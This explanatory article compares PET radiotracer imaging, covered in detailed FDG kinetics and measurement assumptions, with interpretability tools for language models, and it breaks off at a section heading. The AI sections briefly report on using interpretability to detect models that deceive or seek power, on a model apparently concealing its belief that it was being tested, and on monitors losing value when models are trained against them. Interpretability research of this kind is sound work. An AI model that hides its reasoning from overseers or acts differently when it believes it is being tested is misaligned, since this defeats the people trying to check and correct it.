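# Radiotracer imaging as a model for measuring activity inside AI systems, and where the comparison fails

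## What is a radiotracer scan, and why are AI systems compared to scanned organs?

A radiotracer scan is a medical imaging method that follows a small radioactive dose, called a tracer, through the living body. Chemists make the tracer by attaching a radioactive atom to a molecule that the body already handles, or to a closely related molecule. The tracer follows the same path as a natural substance such as glucose, called the tracee, without disturbing it. Detectors around the patient pick up the radiation, and a computer turns the detections into a picture of where the tracer went. Further calculations on the picture give a rate, such as how much glucose a patch of brain consumes each minute. The two main forms are positron emission tomography (PET) and single-photon emission computed tomography (SPECT).

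Researchers and journalists often describe the tools for studying artificial neural networks in the language of medical scanning. The comparison is natural because a large language model, like an organ, depends on internal activity that makes little sense to an observer, and doctors have decades of practice at measuring such activity in organs without surgery. For the comparison to be more than a figure of speech, something in a network must be able to do the jobs that the tracer and the scanner do in a hospital.

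### One PET scan, from injection to image

Most PET scans of metabolism use fluorodeoxyglucose (FDG), which is glucose with one hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen) replaced by an atom of radioactive fluorine-18. Cells take up FDG and trap it. Half of the fluorine-18 decays every 110 minutes, which leaves enough time for a manufacturer to make FDG off site and drive it to the hospital.

To measure how much glucose different parts of a patient's brain are using, a technologist injects FDG, a glucose analogue labelled with radioactive fluorine, into a vein. A typical dose is 245 megabecquerels, meaning that 245 million fluorine atoms decay every second. That dose contains only about 2.3 trillion radioactive atoms, while an adult's blood holds more than ten billion trillion glucose molecules. Because ordinary glucose outnumbers the labelled molecules by billions to one, the tracer barely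 affects the chemistry it is used to measure.

The blood carries the FDG to the brain, where it enters cells much as glucose does. An enzyme called hexokinase then attaches a phosphate group to it, as it would to glucose. Glucose goes on to the next reaction, but FDG can't, because that reaction needs the hydroxyl group that the fluorine replaced. FDG also can't easily leave the cell, because the phosphate gives it an electric charge. So it builds up, and it builds up faster in cells that are using more glucose. The patient waits about an hour while this happens, and nearly a third of the fluorine-18 decays in that time.

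Each decaying nucleus emits a positron, the positively charged antiparticle of the electron. The positron usually travels less than a millimetre through the tissue before it slows down and meets an electron. The two annihilate each other, producing a pair of 511-kiloelectronvolt gamma rays that fly off in almost exactly opposite directions. Rings of crystals surround the patient's head, and a gamma ray that strikes a crystal makes a flash of light. The scanner counts only pairs of flashes that occur in two crystals within about 6 to 12 nanoseconds of each other. Each pair, called a coincidence, means that a decay probably took place somewhere on the straight line between the two crystals.

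One such line gives little information about where the tracer is. A full scan collects millions of them, and a reconstruction program works out which distribution of tracer most plausibly produced them. The usual method starts from a guess, calculates the coincidences it would produce, compares them with the recorded ones, adjusts the guess and repeats. The program also has to correct for known errors in the data. Some gamma rays bounce off tissue and reach the detectors from a misleading direction. Two unrelated decays sometimes contribute one gamma ray each at the same moment and are recorded as a pair. Tissue also absorbs more of the gamma rays that start deep in the body, so without correction, deep structures would appear to hold less FDG than they do. Many hospitals take an X-ray CT scan in the same session partly to correct for this absorption.

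The scan produces an image of how much radioactivity each small block of tissue contains. A healthy brain burns glucose quickly and appears bright, but the region where a patient's epileptic seizures start often looks dim in a scan taken between seizures. Because the image shows only where the label ended up, calculating how much glucose the tissue consumed per minute also requires a set of equations for uptake and a record of how much tracer the blood delivered.

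To measure blood flow, a hospital can use a different tracer, water labelled with oxygen-15. Cells don't trap water as they trap FDG, so it washes in and out with the blood, and the radioactivity that reaches a region soon after the injection depends mainly on how much blood reaches it. Researchers have often used blood flow as a sign of brain activity, which is a further assumption. Oxygen-15 has a half-life of two minutes, so the hospital needs a cyclotron (a particle accelerator that makes the isotope) very close by. But because only about 3 percent of the label remains after ten minutes, the same volunteer can then have a new dose and do a different task.

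SPECT uses isotopes that emit gamma rays one at a time. Because there is no second gamma ray travelling the opposite way to define a line, the camera needs a collimator, a thick plate full of narrow holes that lets through only gamma rays travelling in the right direction. The collimator absorbs most of the rest, so SPECT images are generally poorer than PET images. SPECT scanners are cheaper, and more hospitals own one.

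### What there is to scan in a transformer

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, and nearly all of these are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights. Usually, a program feeds the network enormous amounts of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the network gets better at predicting what comes next. After training, the weights stay fixed unless somebody trains the network further.

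The text goes in as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The network looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. In Keller and Eisenmann's illustration, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier in the text. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

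An activation is a number the network computes internally while processing an input. Activations differ for every input and for every token within it, while the weights stay the same.

The layers communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. For a single token, the arithmetic of one layer is

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention's addition + the feed-forward part's addition.

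The feed-forward addition is a sum over thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron adds its activation multiplied by one fixed vector, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. For example, a neuron with an activation of 3 adds three times its vector to the stream, while one with an activation of zero adds nothing.

A network's activations are easier to observe than the inside of a skull, because anyone who holds the weights can run the network and copy out every activation exactly. Knowing what the numbers mean is harder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations carry rich information about what a model is computing, but a person who looks at them sees only raw numbers. Keller and Eisenmann make a similar point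 about the whole machine. Engineers understand the chips and can write down every matrix multiplication, but they still can't predict from the design and the training data what a large model will be able to do.

### How the brain scan entered the discussion

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to close this gap, and its researchers often draw comparisons with neuroscience. *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025), a March 2025 article in Fortune, described a tool built by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, as "a bit like the fMRI scans" neuroscientists use to study people. The tool was a second neural network, called a cross-layer transcoder. The researchers trained it to stand in for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku using units that a person could understand, then traced how those units affected one another. Among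 other things, they found that when Claude writes verse, it picks its rhyming words in advance and builds the line towards them.

Kahn acknowledged that the tool only approximates the original model and leaves out how attention shifts from one part of the prompt to another. An expert also needed several hours to work out the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Hospital scanners have limits too, but they usually examine the patient directly, while this tool examines a simplified copy of the model.

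A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the comparison further in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wrote that researchers had spent years trying to build the equivalent of a very accurate MRI scanner for AI models, one that would "fully reveal" how a model works inside. Two recent advances had persuaded him that this was within reach. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one of its models using sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. It had also begun to trace how features activate one another. For example, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas before answering "Austin".

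The essay's "brain scan" is a checkup of a finished model that would very likely find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weak points that users could exploit. Amodei imagined developers using it as a doctor uses MRI, scanning the model, treating the problem, and scanning again. In a footnote he warned that the scan gradually stops being an independent check if developers train a model against its results, or even consult it too often while adjusting the training. This problem has no real equivalent in medicine, because tumours don't adapt to look healthy on a scan.

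Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a true "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. Separately, he reported that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He did not define "reliably" or "most", so it would be hard to show whether the company had met this goal.

Anthropic's recent statements bear on the 2027 goal only indirectly. The company publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated targets, and the version of 19 October 2026 has no entry listing the goal as met, missed or postponed. In that update, Anthropic retired a separate alignment goal about keeping its models in line with the published document that sets out how Claude should behave. It also reported less specific progress on interpretability, saying that the methods had become an important part of how it assesses alignment and that evidence from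 them appeared in all its recent system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shows what such evidence can look like. They trained a pair of language models to translate activations into English and back, and before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 they used the translations to find cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

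On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed course over the past year. The team had put most of its effort into a long-term attempt to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned behaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. This is arguably a step towards the 2027 goal, which was always to detect problems and didn't require complete understanding, though it looks like a step back from the MRI that would "fully reveal" a model.

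Amodei still thinks it matters how well developers can see inside a model. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this partly determines whether they lose control of it. He had already called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up.

These comparisons borrow from several different machines. An ordinary MRI scan, such as one used to look for a tumour, shows anatomy. Functional MRI, Kahn's example, shows changes over time without an injected radiotracer. It relies on the BOLD signal, which arises because blood that has given up its oxygen has slightly different magnetic properties from blood that hasn't, and an active brain region soon receives more oxygen-rich blood than it needs. Researchers usually report the result as a percentage change from a baseline, not as an absolute amount. PET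 requires an injected radiotracer and can measure an absolute rate. People call all of these "brain scans", and comparisons with AI are similarly loose. One AI research tool is called Neural MRI.

### The four parts of a tracer measurement

Of these instruments, PET makes the most demanding comparison, because each step from the injection to the final number depends on something a critic can check. The measurement requires a label, an organ, a detector, and a model that turns counts into a rate. In the FDG scan, the label is a fluorine-18 atom attached to a molecule that behaves enough like glucose to stand in for it. The organ is the brain, or a marked-out region of it, with blood flowing in and out. The detector is the ring of crystals together with the reconstruction program. The model is the set of equations that converts the radioactivity recorded in the tissue and blood into micromoles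 of glucose per minute for every 100 grams of brain.

It is not obvious what in a transformer would correspond to each part of a radiotracer scan. Fluorine-18, for example, works as a label because there is a substance to follow, since glucose molecules travel from the blood into the cell. There may not be anything that travels through a network in that sense. A researcher can add a chosen vector to the residual stream and look for it in later layers, or plant marked sentences in the training data and look for their effects in the finished model. It is unclear whether either label would follow the path that unmarked signals or sentences take, and whether it would be small enough not to change that path.

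It is unclear which part of an AI system corresponds to the organ. It might be a single layer, the whole network, or the chips that run it. Of these, only the chips consume energy as tissue does.

A PET scanner has to work from outside the body with a faint, noisy signal, and much of its engineering exists to cope with that. Software can copy an AI system's activations easily and without error, so mistakes in interpretability must come from something other than detection.

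A radiotracer scan also needs a model to turn counts into a rate. A neuron's activation can be read exactly as 3, but we would need a similar model to know what quantity the 3 measures and per unit of what.

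## How do radioactive counts become a metabolic rate?

PET researchers turn counts into a rate using the tracer principle, by which they infer the behaviour of a large unlabelled quantity from a small labelled sample. Suppose one in every million glucose molecules in the blood carries a label. If a piece of tissue consumes 50 labelled molecules a minute, it consumes about 50 million glucose molecules a minute in total. This calculation assumes isotope proportionality, meaning that labelled and unlabelled molecules move and react alike, or differ by a known factor.

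Around 1911, Ernest Rutherford asked the chemist George de Hevesy to separate a radioactive substance called radium D from the lead it was mixed with. Hevesy couldn't do it, because radium D is itself a form of lead, but the failure led him to the principle. In 1913 he and Friedrich Paneth applied it by mixing radium D into ordinary lead, making lead salts that barely dissolve in water, and using the water's radioactivity to work out how much lead had dissolved. Ten years later Hevesy followed lead through bean plants in a similar way, and his work on tracers won him the 1943 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

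For a chemical reaction in living tissue, Sokoloff (1981), in *Localization of Functional Activity in the Central Nervous System*, gives the general rule as

rate of reaction = labelled product formed ÷ (correction factor × integrated specific activity of the starting material).

Specific activity is the amount of label per unit of the natural substance, which is one in a million in the example above. "Integrated" means added up over the experiment, which is necessary because the proportion of label in the blood changes from minute to minute after an injection. The correction factor is 1 if the label doesn't change how the molecule behaves.

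### Labelled glucose and a labelled substitute

A true isotopic label changes only the nucleus of an atom. A glucose molecule with one carbon-14 atom is about 1 percent heavier than an ordinary one and reacts almost identically, so its correction factor is very close to 1. FDG is only an analogue of glucose, so researchers have to measure its correction factor experimentally.

Louis Sokoloff, the neuroscientist whose method FDG scanning descends from, first tried using labelled glucose. As Sokoloff (1989) recalled in *Localization of Metabolic and Functional Activities in Brain*, he gave up on carbon-14 glucose in 1956 because the brain lost the labelled products too fast. Much of the label leaves as carbon dioxide, and in people a significant amount has gone within two minutes of the start of an infusion. A short enough experiment would have avoided this loss, but glucose in the tissue takes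 time to catch up with glucose in the blood, so he couldn't have told what proportion of the tissue's glucose carried the label.

The substitute he later used was deoxyglucose, which has a hydrogen atom where FDG has its fluorine. In large doses deoxyglucose causes a coma like that of very low blood sugar, even when blood sugar is normal or high. Like FDG, it gets stuck in brain cells after the first reaction, and the build-up blocks the processing of glucose. In a trace dose the trapped product does no harm and keeps the label in place long enough to measure. *Relation Between Physiological Function and Energy Metabolism in the Central Nervous System* (Sokoloff, 1977) gives the product's average half-life as 7.7 hours in grey matter and 9.7 hours in white matter.

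Sokoloff's group injected rats with carbon-14 deoxyglucose, took a series of arterial blood samples, and killed the animals about 45 minutes later. They froze the brains, cut them into slices 20 micrometres thick and left the slices against X-ray film for five or six days. The darkness of the film showed how much carbon-14 was at each point. The calculated rate of glucose use ranged from about 50 to 200 micromoles per 100 grams per minute across the rat brain, and was highest in the inferior colliculus, which processes sound. PET uses the same principle in a living person, with fluorine-18 in place of carbon-14 and the ring of detectors in place of the film.

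### Two pools of FDG

The calculation uses a compartment model, a set of equations that treats tissue as a few well-mixed pools exchanging tracer at constant rates. FDG needs two pools. One holds free FDG, which has entered the tissue but not yet reacted, and the other holds FDG that hexokinase has trapped. Three constants describe the traffic:

- K1 is the rate at which FDG crosses from the blood plasma into the tissue, in millilitres of plasma cleared per gram of tissue per minute.
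- k2 is the fraction of the free FDG that returns to the blood each minute.
- k3 is the fraction of the free FDG that hexokinase traps each minute.

Each pool changes by what comes in minus what goes out:

change in free FDG per minute = K1 × plasma FDG − (k2 + k3) × free FDG

change in trapped FDG per minute = k3 × free FDG

*Clustering-Based Linear Least Square Fitting Method for Generation of Parametric Images* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2007) uses these equations and calls the model a three-compartment one because it counts the plasma as well. The scanner can't distinguish free FDG from trapped FDG, and it also picks up tracer in the region's blood vessels. So a program adds the two pools and a few percent of the blood signal, adjusting the constants until the total fits the measured curve.

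To get a single rate from three constants, imagine holding the plasma concentration steady. Free FDG builds up until as much leaves the pool as enters it, which happens when

free FDG = K1 × plasma FDG ÷ (k2 + k3).

Putting this into the second equation gives the rate of trapping:

trapped per minute = [K1·k3/(k2 + k3)] × plasma FDG.

The part in square brackets is the uptake constant, Ki. It is the rate of entry, K1, multiplied by the share of entering molecules that end up trapped, k3/(k2 + k3).

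In a real scan the plasma concentration rises sharply and then falls, but the same constant applies. Once nearly all the free FDG has either reacted or returned to the blood, the amount trapped equals Ki times the plasma concentration added up over the whole period. Sokoloff waited 45 minutes partly because little free deoxyglucose remained by then, so the result hardly depended on the exact values of the three constants, which his group had measured in other rats.

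Ki is also easier to estimate accurately than the constants that make it up. In the noisiest of their simulated scans, Huang and colleagues estimated k3 as 0.038, when the true value was 0.050. When they estimated Ki directly from the same data, they got the correct value of 0.050.

### From FDG to glucose

Ki describes FDG. Glucose has an uptake constant of its own, and multiplying that by the plasma glucose concentration would give the rate of glucose use directly, but an FDG scan doesn't measure it. The lumped constant is the ratio of the two: the uptake constant for FDG divided by the one for glucose. So

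glucose rate = Ki × plasma glucose ÷ lumped constant.

For example, if a region has a K1 of 0.10, a k2 of 0.15 and a k3 of 0.06, the share trapped is 0.06 ÷ 0.21, or about 29 percent. Ki is therefore 0.10 × 0.286 = 0.0286 millilitres per gram per minute, a little higher than the 0.025 that Huang and colleagues found in the part of a healthy volunteer's scan where uptake was fastest. If the person's plasma holds 5 micromoles of glucose per millilitre, multiplying Ki by 5 gives 0.143 micromoles per gram per minute, or 14.3 per 100 grams. Dividing by a lumped constant of 0.81 gives a glucose use of about 17.6 micromoles per 100 grams per minute. With a lumped constant of 0.52, the same scan and blood samples give about 27.5, which is 56 percent higher.

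Both lumped constants come from published measurements on human brains. The review *Kinetic modeling and parametric imaging with dynamic PET for oncological applications* (Dimitrakopoulou-Strauss, Pan and Sachpekidis, 2020) attributes the 0.52 to Reivich and colleagues and the 0.81 to Hasselbalch and colleagues. It also quotes 0.46 from Sokoloff's work on rats, which is the mean for 15 conscious rats in a table that Sokoloff credits to his group's original 1977 paper. Nine anaesthetised rats averaged 0.512, a difference that was not statistically significant, and all 26 rats in the table averaged 0.481. Sokoloff's 1977 review gives 0.483 for the rat, close to the combined figure.

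Sokoloff's tracer was deoxyglucose, so none of his values applies to FDG. *Operational lumped constant for FDG in normal adult male rats* (2007) compares the two tracers in awake rats using Sokoloff's procedure. The lumped constant for FDG was 0.71, about 50% higher than the value for deoxyglucose.

*The FDG lumped constant in normal human brain* (2002) provides perhaps the most direct evidence in people. The researchers scanned ten healthy subjects with both FDG and carbon-11 glucose, a true isotopic label, so they could measure both rates independently. They found a lumped constant of 0.89 for the whole brain.

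| Tracer and subjects | Lumped constant (± standard deviation) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Deoxyglucose, conscious rats | 0.464 ± 0.099 | Sokoloff |
| Deoxyglucose, conscious rhesus monkeys | 0.344 ± 0.095 | Sokoloff |
| Deoxyglucose, anaesthetised cats | 0.411 ± 0.013 | Sokoloff |
| Deoxyglucose, conscious beagle puppies | 0.558 ± 0.082 | Sokoloff |
| FDG, awake rats | 0.71 | *Operational lumped constant for FDG in normal adult male rats* |
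| FDG, people (Reivich) | 0.52 | Dimitrakopoulou-Strauss and colleagues |
| FDG, people (Hasselbalch) | 0.81 ± 0.15 | Dimitrakopoulou-Strauss and colleagues |
| FDG, people (carbon-11 glucose comparison) | 0.89 ± 0.08 | *The FDG lumped constant in normal human brain* |

The two higher human values agree within their spread, and 0.52 is nearly two standard deviations below the lower of them. A value above 0.8 therefore looks more likely for a healthy human brain at rest, which would favour the lower glucose rate in the worked example. Dimitrakopoulou-Strauss and colleagues note that researchers often set the constant to 1. The result is then a rate for FDG, expressed in units of glucose.

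There is a good reason to expect the lumped constant to vary. FDG crosses into the brain more readily than glucose does, but hexokinase then processes it more slowly. Gejl, Lerche and colleagues (2013), in *Glucagon-like peptide-1 (GLP-1) raises blood-brain glucose transfer capacity*, take the ratio of FDG to glucose to be 1.48 for transport and 0.39 for the hexokinase step. From these they calculate

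lumped constant = 0.39 + (1.48 − 0.39) × k3/(k2 + k3).

The review *Four decades of mapping and quantifying neuroreceptors at work in vivo* says the lumped constant "really is not a constant but a variable". If nearly all the FDG that enters the tissue leaks back out, the hexokinase step determines the lumped constant, which is then close to 0.39. If the tissue traps nearly all the FDG that enters, only transport matters and the value approaches 1.48. For the region in the worked example, where the trapped share is 0.286, the formula gives 0.70, and the glucose rate becomes 20.4. When blood sugar is low, less glucose competes for hexokinase, so the tissue traps a larger share of the FDG and the lumped constant rises.

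### Blood samples and shortcuts

The input function is the record of how much FDG the blood delivered during the scan. Without it, researchers can't tell whether a region is bright because its tissue uses a lot of glucose or because the blood delivered a lot of FDG. The standard way to measure it is to take blood samples through a catheter in an artery, every few seconds at first and every few minutes later. This is unpleasant for the patient, so researchers have looked for alternatives. One is to sample a hand vein after heating the hand to 44°C, which makes the venous blood resemble arterial blood. Another is to measure the FDG concentration in a large vessel, such as the aorta, from the image itself.

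The Patlak plot simplifies the rest of the calculation. A few minutes after the injection, free FDG in the tissue settles into a roughly constant ratio to FDG in the plasma. From then on the total in the tissue is Ki times the accumulated plasma concentration, plus a fixed multiple of the current plasma concentration. Dividing everything by the current plasma concentration gives the equation of a straight line:

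tissue ÷ plasma = Ki × (accumulated plasma ÷ plasma) + constant.

A researcher plots the left-hand side against the quantity in brackets, and the slope of the line is Ki. The horizontal axis is in minutes, but its value increases faster than clock time because the plasma concentration is falling. In the region from the worked example, an increase of 40 minutes on this axis would raise the line by 40 × 0.0286, or 1.14.

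The shortcut does not give separate values for K1, k2 and k3, but it seems to lose little else. Prando, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference between the Patlak Ki and the full-model Ki in the brains of 14 rats (*Comparison of different quantification methods for 18F-fluorodeoxyglucose-positron emission tomography studies*). Huang and colleagues compared their own method with the Patlak plot pixel by pixel in one volunteer. The two sets of values fell very nearly on a straight line, but its slope was 1.09, so they were not quite interchangeable.

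Most hospital scans use something simpler still, the standardised uptake value (SUV):

SUV = radioactivity per kilogram of tissue ÷ (injected radioactivity ÷ body mass).

A dose of 245 megabecquerels in a 70-kilogram patient averages 3.5 megabecquerels per kilogram. A tumour holding 21 megabecquerels per kilogram has an SUV of 6, which means it holds six times as much as it would if the dose had spread evenly through the body. The calculation needs one image, usually taken an hour after injection, and no blood samples. But the SUV depends on the delay before the scan and on the scanner's settings, and Dimitrakopoulou-Strauss and colleagues warn that even slight differences in procedure make values from different hospitals hard to compare.

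More seriously, the SUV can miss a large change in metabolism. In *Effect of starvation on brain glucose metabolism and 18F-2-fluoro-2-deoxyglucose uptake*, Buschiazzo, Cossu and colleagues (2018) compared nine mice starved for 48 hours with nine that had fasted for only six. By the Patlak method, which accounts for the tracer in the blood, glucose use was 46.1 nanomoles per gram per minute in the starved brains and 119.5 in the controls. Yet the SUV of the starved brains was no lower, averaging 2.59 against 2.00 in the controls, a difference that could easily be chance. The starved animals' muscles had almost stopped taking up FDG, so the tracer stayed in the blood longer and the brain had more time to collect it.

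### Why a trace dose responds in proportion

The model assumes that twice as much tracer leads to twice as much uptake. At first sight this can't be right, because hexokinase has a maximum speed and in the brain it is working close to the limit that the conditions there allow. The usual description of such an enzyme is the Michaelis–Menten equation:

speed as a fraction of the maximum = G ÷ (Km + G),

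where G is the concentration of glucose and Km is the concentration at which the enzyme runs at half its maximum speed. Angleys, Jespersen and Østergaard (2016), in *The Effects of Capillary Transit Time Heterogeneity (CTH) on the Cerebral Uptake*, set Km at 0.05 millimolar for both glucose and FDG. They put the glucose in resting human brain tissue at about 1.3 millimolar. Rounding this down to 1 for simplicity, the enzyme runs at 1 ÷ 1.05, or 95 percent of its maximum. Adding more glucose would hardly speed it up.

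FDG has to compete with that glucose for the same enzyme. If c is the concentration of FDG, the equation for two competing substances gives

FDG speed as a fraction of its maximum = c ÷ [Km × (1 + G/Km) + c] = c ÷ (1.05 + c).

When c is tiny, the c in the denominator makes no practical difference, and the speed is simply c ÷ 1.05. Uptake is then proportional to dose. The glucose has already determined how busy the enzyme is, and the tracer gets a share of the enzyme's time that matches its share of the molecules. When c is large, the tracer itself starts to crowd the enzyme, and proportionality fails:

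| FDG concentration (millimolar) | Actual speed (fraction of maximum) | Speed if strictly proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00095 | 0.00095 |
| 0.01 | 0.0094 | 0.0095 |
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.095 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

In the model of Angleys and colleagues, the tracer concentration in plasma stays below 0.005 millimolar. Even if the tracer reached that level in the tissue, its uptake would be less than half a percent lower than if it were strictly proportional to concentration.

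The same thing happens in any system whose response to a dose follows a smooth curve that starts from zero. Close enough to the starting point, a smooth curve is almost straight. Here the curve expands as

c ÷ (1.05 + c) = (c/1.05) − (c/1.05)² + …

The first term is the proportional response and the second is the largest error. Halving the dose halves the first term but quarters the second, so the error is always negligible at a small enough dose, a regime called linear response.

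A large dose of FDG would also slow the glucose processing that the scan is meant to measure. With 1 millimolar of FDG present, hexokinase would process glucose at 49 percent of its maximum speed, down from 95 percent.

Tracer uptake is proportional to the amount of tracer but not to the amount of glucose. Suppose tissue glucose doubles from 1 to 2 millimolar. Hexokinase then processes glucose about 2 percent faster, but each FDG molecule competes with twice as many glucose molecules, so uptake of the same trace dose falls by almost half. Someone who looked only at the image would conclude that metabolism had fallen by the same amount. In the simplified case, multiplying by the glucose concentration corrects this, because half the uptake times twice the glucose gives nearly the same answer as before. This is why the formula for the rate includes plasma glucose.

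### What has to hold, and what breaks it

*Mathematical Models for FDG Kinetics in Cancer* (Sommariva, Caviglia and colleagues, 2021) lists most of the conditions that a compartment model needs. Adding the lumped constant brings the total for FDG to seven.

1. The dose has to be a trace. Sokoloff limited his rats to 2.5 micromoles of deoxyglucose per kilogram of body weight. A scanner gives no warning when a dose is too large, because a batch of tracer can contain many unlabelled copies of the analogue, which compete with glucose without adding any radioactivity. Low blood sugar also makes the same dose a bigger share of the total.

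2. The glucose has to be in a steady state, with a constant concentration in the blood and a constant rate of use in the tissue. A recent meal, an insulin injection or a seizure during the uptake period breaks this, and the scan then returns a blurred average of two different states. Holding glucose steady can take a lot of work. To scan people at low blood sugar, Gejl and colleagues infused insulin and glucose for hours and checked the blood every five minutes at the target level, which kept it within about 0.1 millimolar of 3.

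3. Each pool has to be well mixed, so that one concentration describes all of it. Grey and white matter differ too much for this. The constants that Sokoloff reported for rats give a Ki of 0.033 in grey matter and 0.010 in white. The scanner that Gejl and colleagues used resolves details of 4 to 5 millimetres, which is more than the thickness of most human cortex, so a reading from the cortex nearly always includes some white matter. The Ki for such a mixture is still roughly the average of the two tissues, but the fitted K1, k2 and k3 may describe neither.

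4. Exchange has to be first-order, meaning that the flow out of a pool is a fixed fraction of what the pool contains. This follows from the linear response of a trace dose, but the fraction stays fixed only while the glucose does. In the simplified example, a fall in tissue glucose from 1 to 0.5 millimolar would nearly double k3 in the middle of the scan.

5. The model has to account for all the tracer, after a correction for radioactive decay. Sokoloff's version assumes that trapped tracer never escapes. With a half-life of 7.7 hours, at most about 6.5 percent of it would be lost in 45 minutes, which is tolerable. Dimitrakopoulou-Strauss and colleagues say that the loss of phosphate from FDG in tumours may be slow but isn't negligible, and they include a fourth constant, k4, for it. If a researcher leaves k4 out, the Patlak line bends downwards at late times. Some other tracers break down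 into labelled fragments that the scanner can't distinguish from the original. An hour after an injection of fluorothymidine, a tracer of cell division, only 74 percent of the radioactivity in the blood still belonged to the tracer.

6. Researchers have to know the input. A blood sample from the wrist reaches the counter later than the same blood reaches the brain, and the sharp peak after the injection spreads out in the vessels and the catheter. Images of small arteries blur into the surrounding tissue. The liver is especially awkward because it draws blood from both an artery and the portal vein, and the tracer arrives later and more spread out through the vein. If the recorded input is 10 percent too high throughout, Ki comes out about 9 percent too low.

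7. The correction factor has to be stable, or at least known for the tissue and the state in question. Sometimes it is. Buschiazzo and colleagues checked it by incubating brains from starved and control mice in a dish, where they could measure the disappearance of glucose directly. The FDG rate was 63 percent of the glucose rate in both groups, though with only three brains in each. It may be less stable when a brain region becomes active. Angleys and colleagues calculate that blood flow and tissue glucose then change in ways that raise the lumped constant, and that a researcher who keeps the resting value could overestimate the increase in glucose use by as much as 50 percent. Regions differ as well. In the carbon-11 comparison the cerebellum had a lumped constant of 0.78, so applying the whole-brain value of 0.89 would make its glucose use look 12 percent too low. Nothing in the scan would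 reveal the mistake, because the lumped constant enters only after the fitting is finished, and the curves fit the data equally well whichever value the researcher chooses.

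## What can a tracer scan not tell us about an organ?

Tracer scans work very well for some questions about an organ. Many tumours take up more glucose than the tissue around them, so a whole-body FDG scan can show where a cancer has spread. Inflamed tissue also takes up FDG, so a doctor may still need a biopsy. A blood-flow scan of the heart can show which part of the muscle gets too little blood because of a narrowed artery. In the brain, resting glucose use falls in different places in different dementias, and doctors use these patterns to tell Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia and dementia with Lewy bodies. In Alzheimer's, according to the review *Brain Glucose Metabolism in Health, Obesity, and Cognitive Decline*, glucose use falls first in the posterior cingulate cortex, near the midline towards the back of the brain, and later in the temporal and parietal lobes on both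 sides. The occipital lobe usually keeps its normal rate.

All of these uses depend on where the tracer goes and how much arrives, so the doctor does not need to know what the tissue was doing with the glucose. Brain researchers often want to know this, but even a perfectly accurate rate of glucose use gives them only part of the answer.

### One rate, many possible causes

A glucose rate is the sum of all glucose use in the tissue. Neurons spend much of their energy pumping ions back across their membranes after a signal, whether the signal excites the next cell or inhibits it. *Acute psilocin increased cortical activity in rat* points out that excitation and inhibition can rise together, which raises a region's metabolism but leaves its net activity unchanged. A region could also use the same amount of glucose to recognise two different faces, since each face may activate different neurons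 but a similar number of them.

Both neurons and astrocytes, a type of support cell (or glial cell), take up FDG. Astrocytes clear away glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, after neurons release it. The review *Deciphering the Astrocyte Reaction in Alzheimer's Disease* describes PET experiments in rats by Zimmer and colleagues, who found that astrocytes contribute to the FDG signal. The astrocytes' glucose use depended on their uptake of glutamate, and stopped when the researchers blocked the transporter that brings glutamate in. Part of the FDG signal may therefore reflect neurons' activity only indirectly, through astrocytes' uptake of the glutamate that neurons release.

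Researchers disagree about how much of the brain's glucose astrocytes use. *Plasma biomarkers of neuroinflammation and neurodegeneration in relation to cerebral glucose hypometabolism* says that astrocytes consume about half of the energy the brain gets from glucose, while *Astrocytic GPR55 receptors promote glycolysis* says that neurons consume most of the glucose at rest. Researchers also disagree about which cells take up the extra glucose when the brain becomes more active. One view is that astrocytes take it up, turn it into lactate and pass the lactate to neurons as fuel, and another is that active neurons take up the glucose themselves.

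One way to settle this is to measure each cell type separately. *Early metabolic changes in the brain of Alzheimer’s disease rats* sorted brain cells after an FDG scan and traced the early changes mainly to cells that carry GLAST, a glutamate transporter typical of astrocytes. But how cell types compare depends on where the cells are. In *Distinct reduction in relative microglial glucose uptake compared to astrocytes and neurons*, a cultured neuron took up about 8 times as much FDG as a cultured astrocyte and about 80 times as much as a cultured microglial cell, one of the brain's immune cells. The proportions were different in cells taken straight from a brain, and the relative uptake of microglia dropped once they left the brain. Measurements in a dish may therefore reveal little about the living organ.

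When researchers removed the glucose transporter Glut1 from the astrocytes of mice, scans showed more FDG in the brain, not less as expected. The mice's cognition and the glucose in their cerebrospinal fluid did not change. *Brain energy metabolism*, a research roadmap for the field, concludes from this that an FDG scan cannot separate the contributions of different cell types or distinguish a change in glucose transport from a change in hexokinase activity. The same problem affects the dementia scans. A dim region in Alzheimer's disease might contain fewer neurons, less active neurons, altered astrocytes or fewer glucose transporters. The diagnosis can still be right because it relies on the pattern of dim regions and doesn't require knowing their cause.

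### Millions of cells, over many minutes

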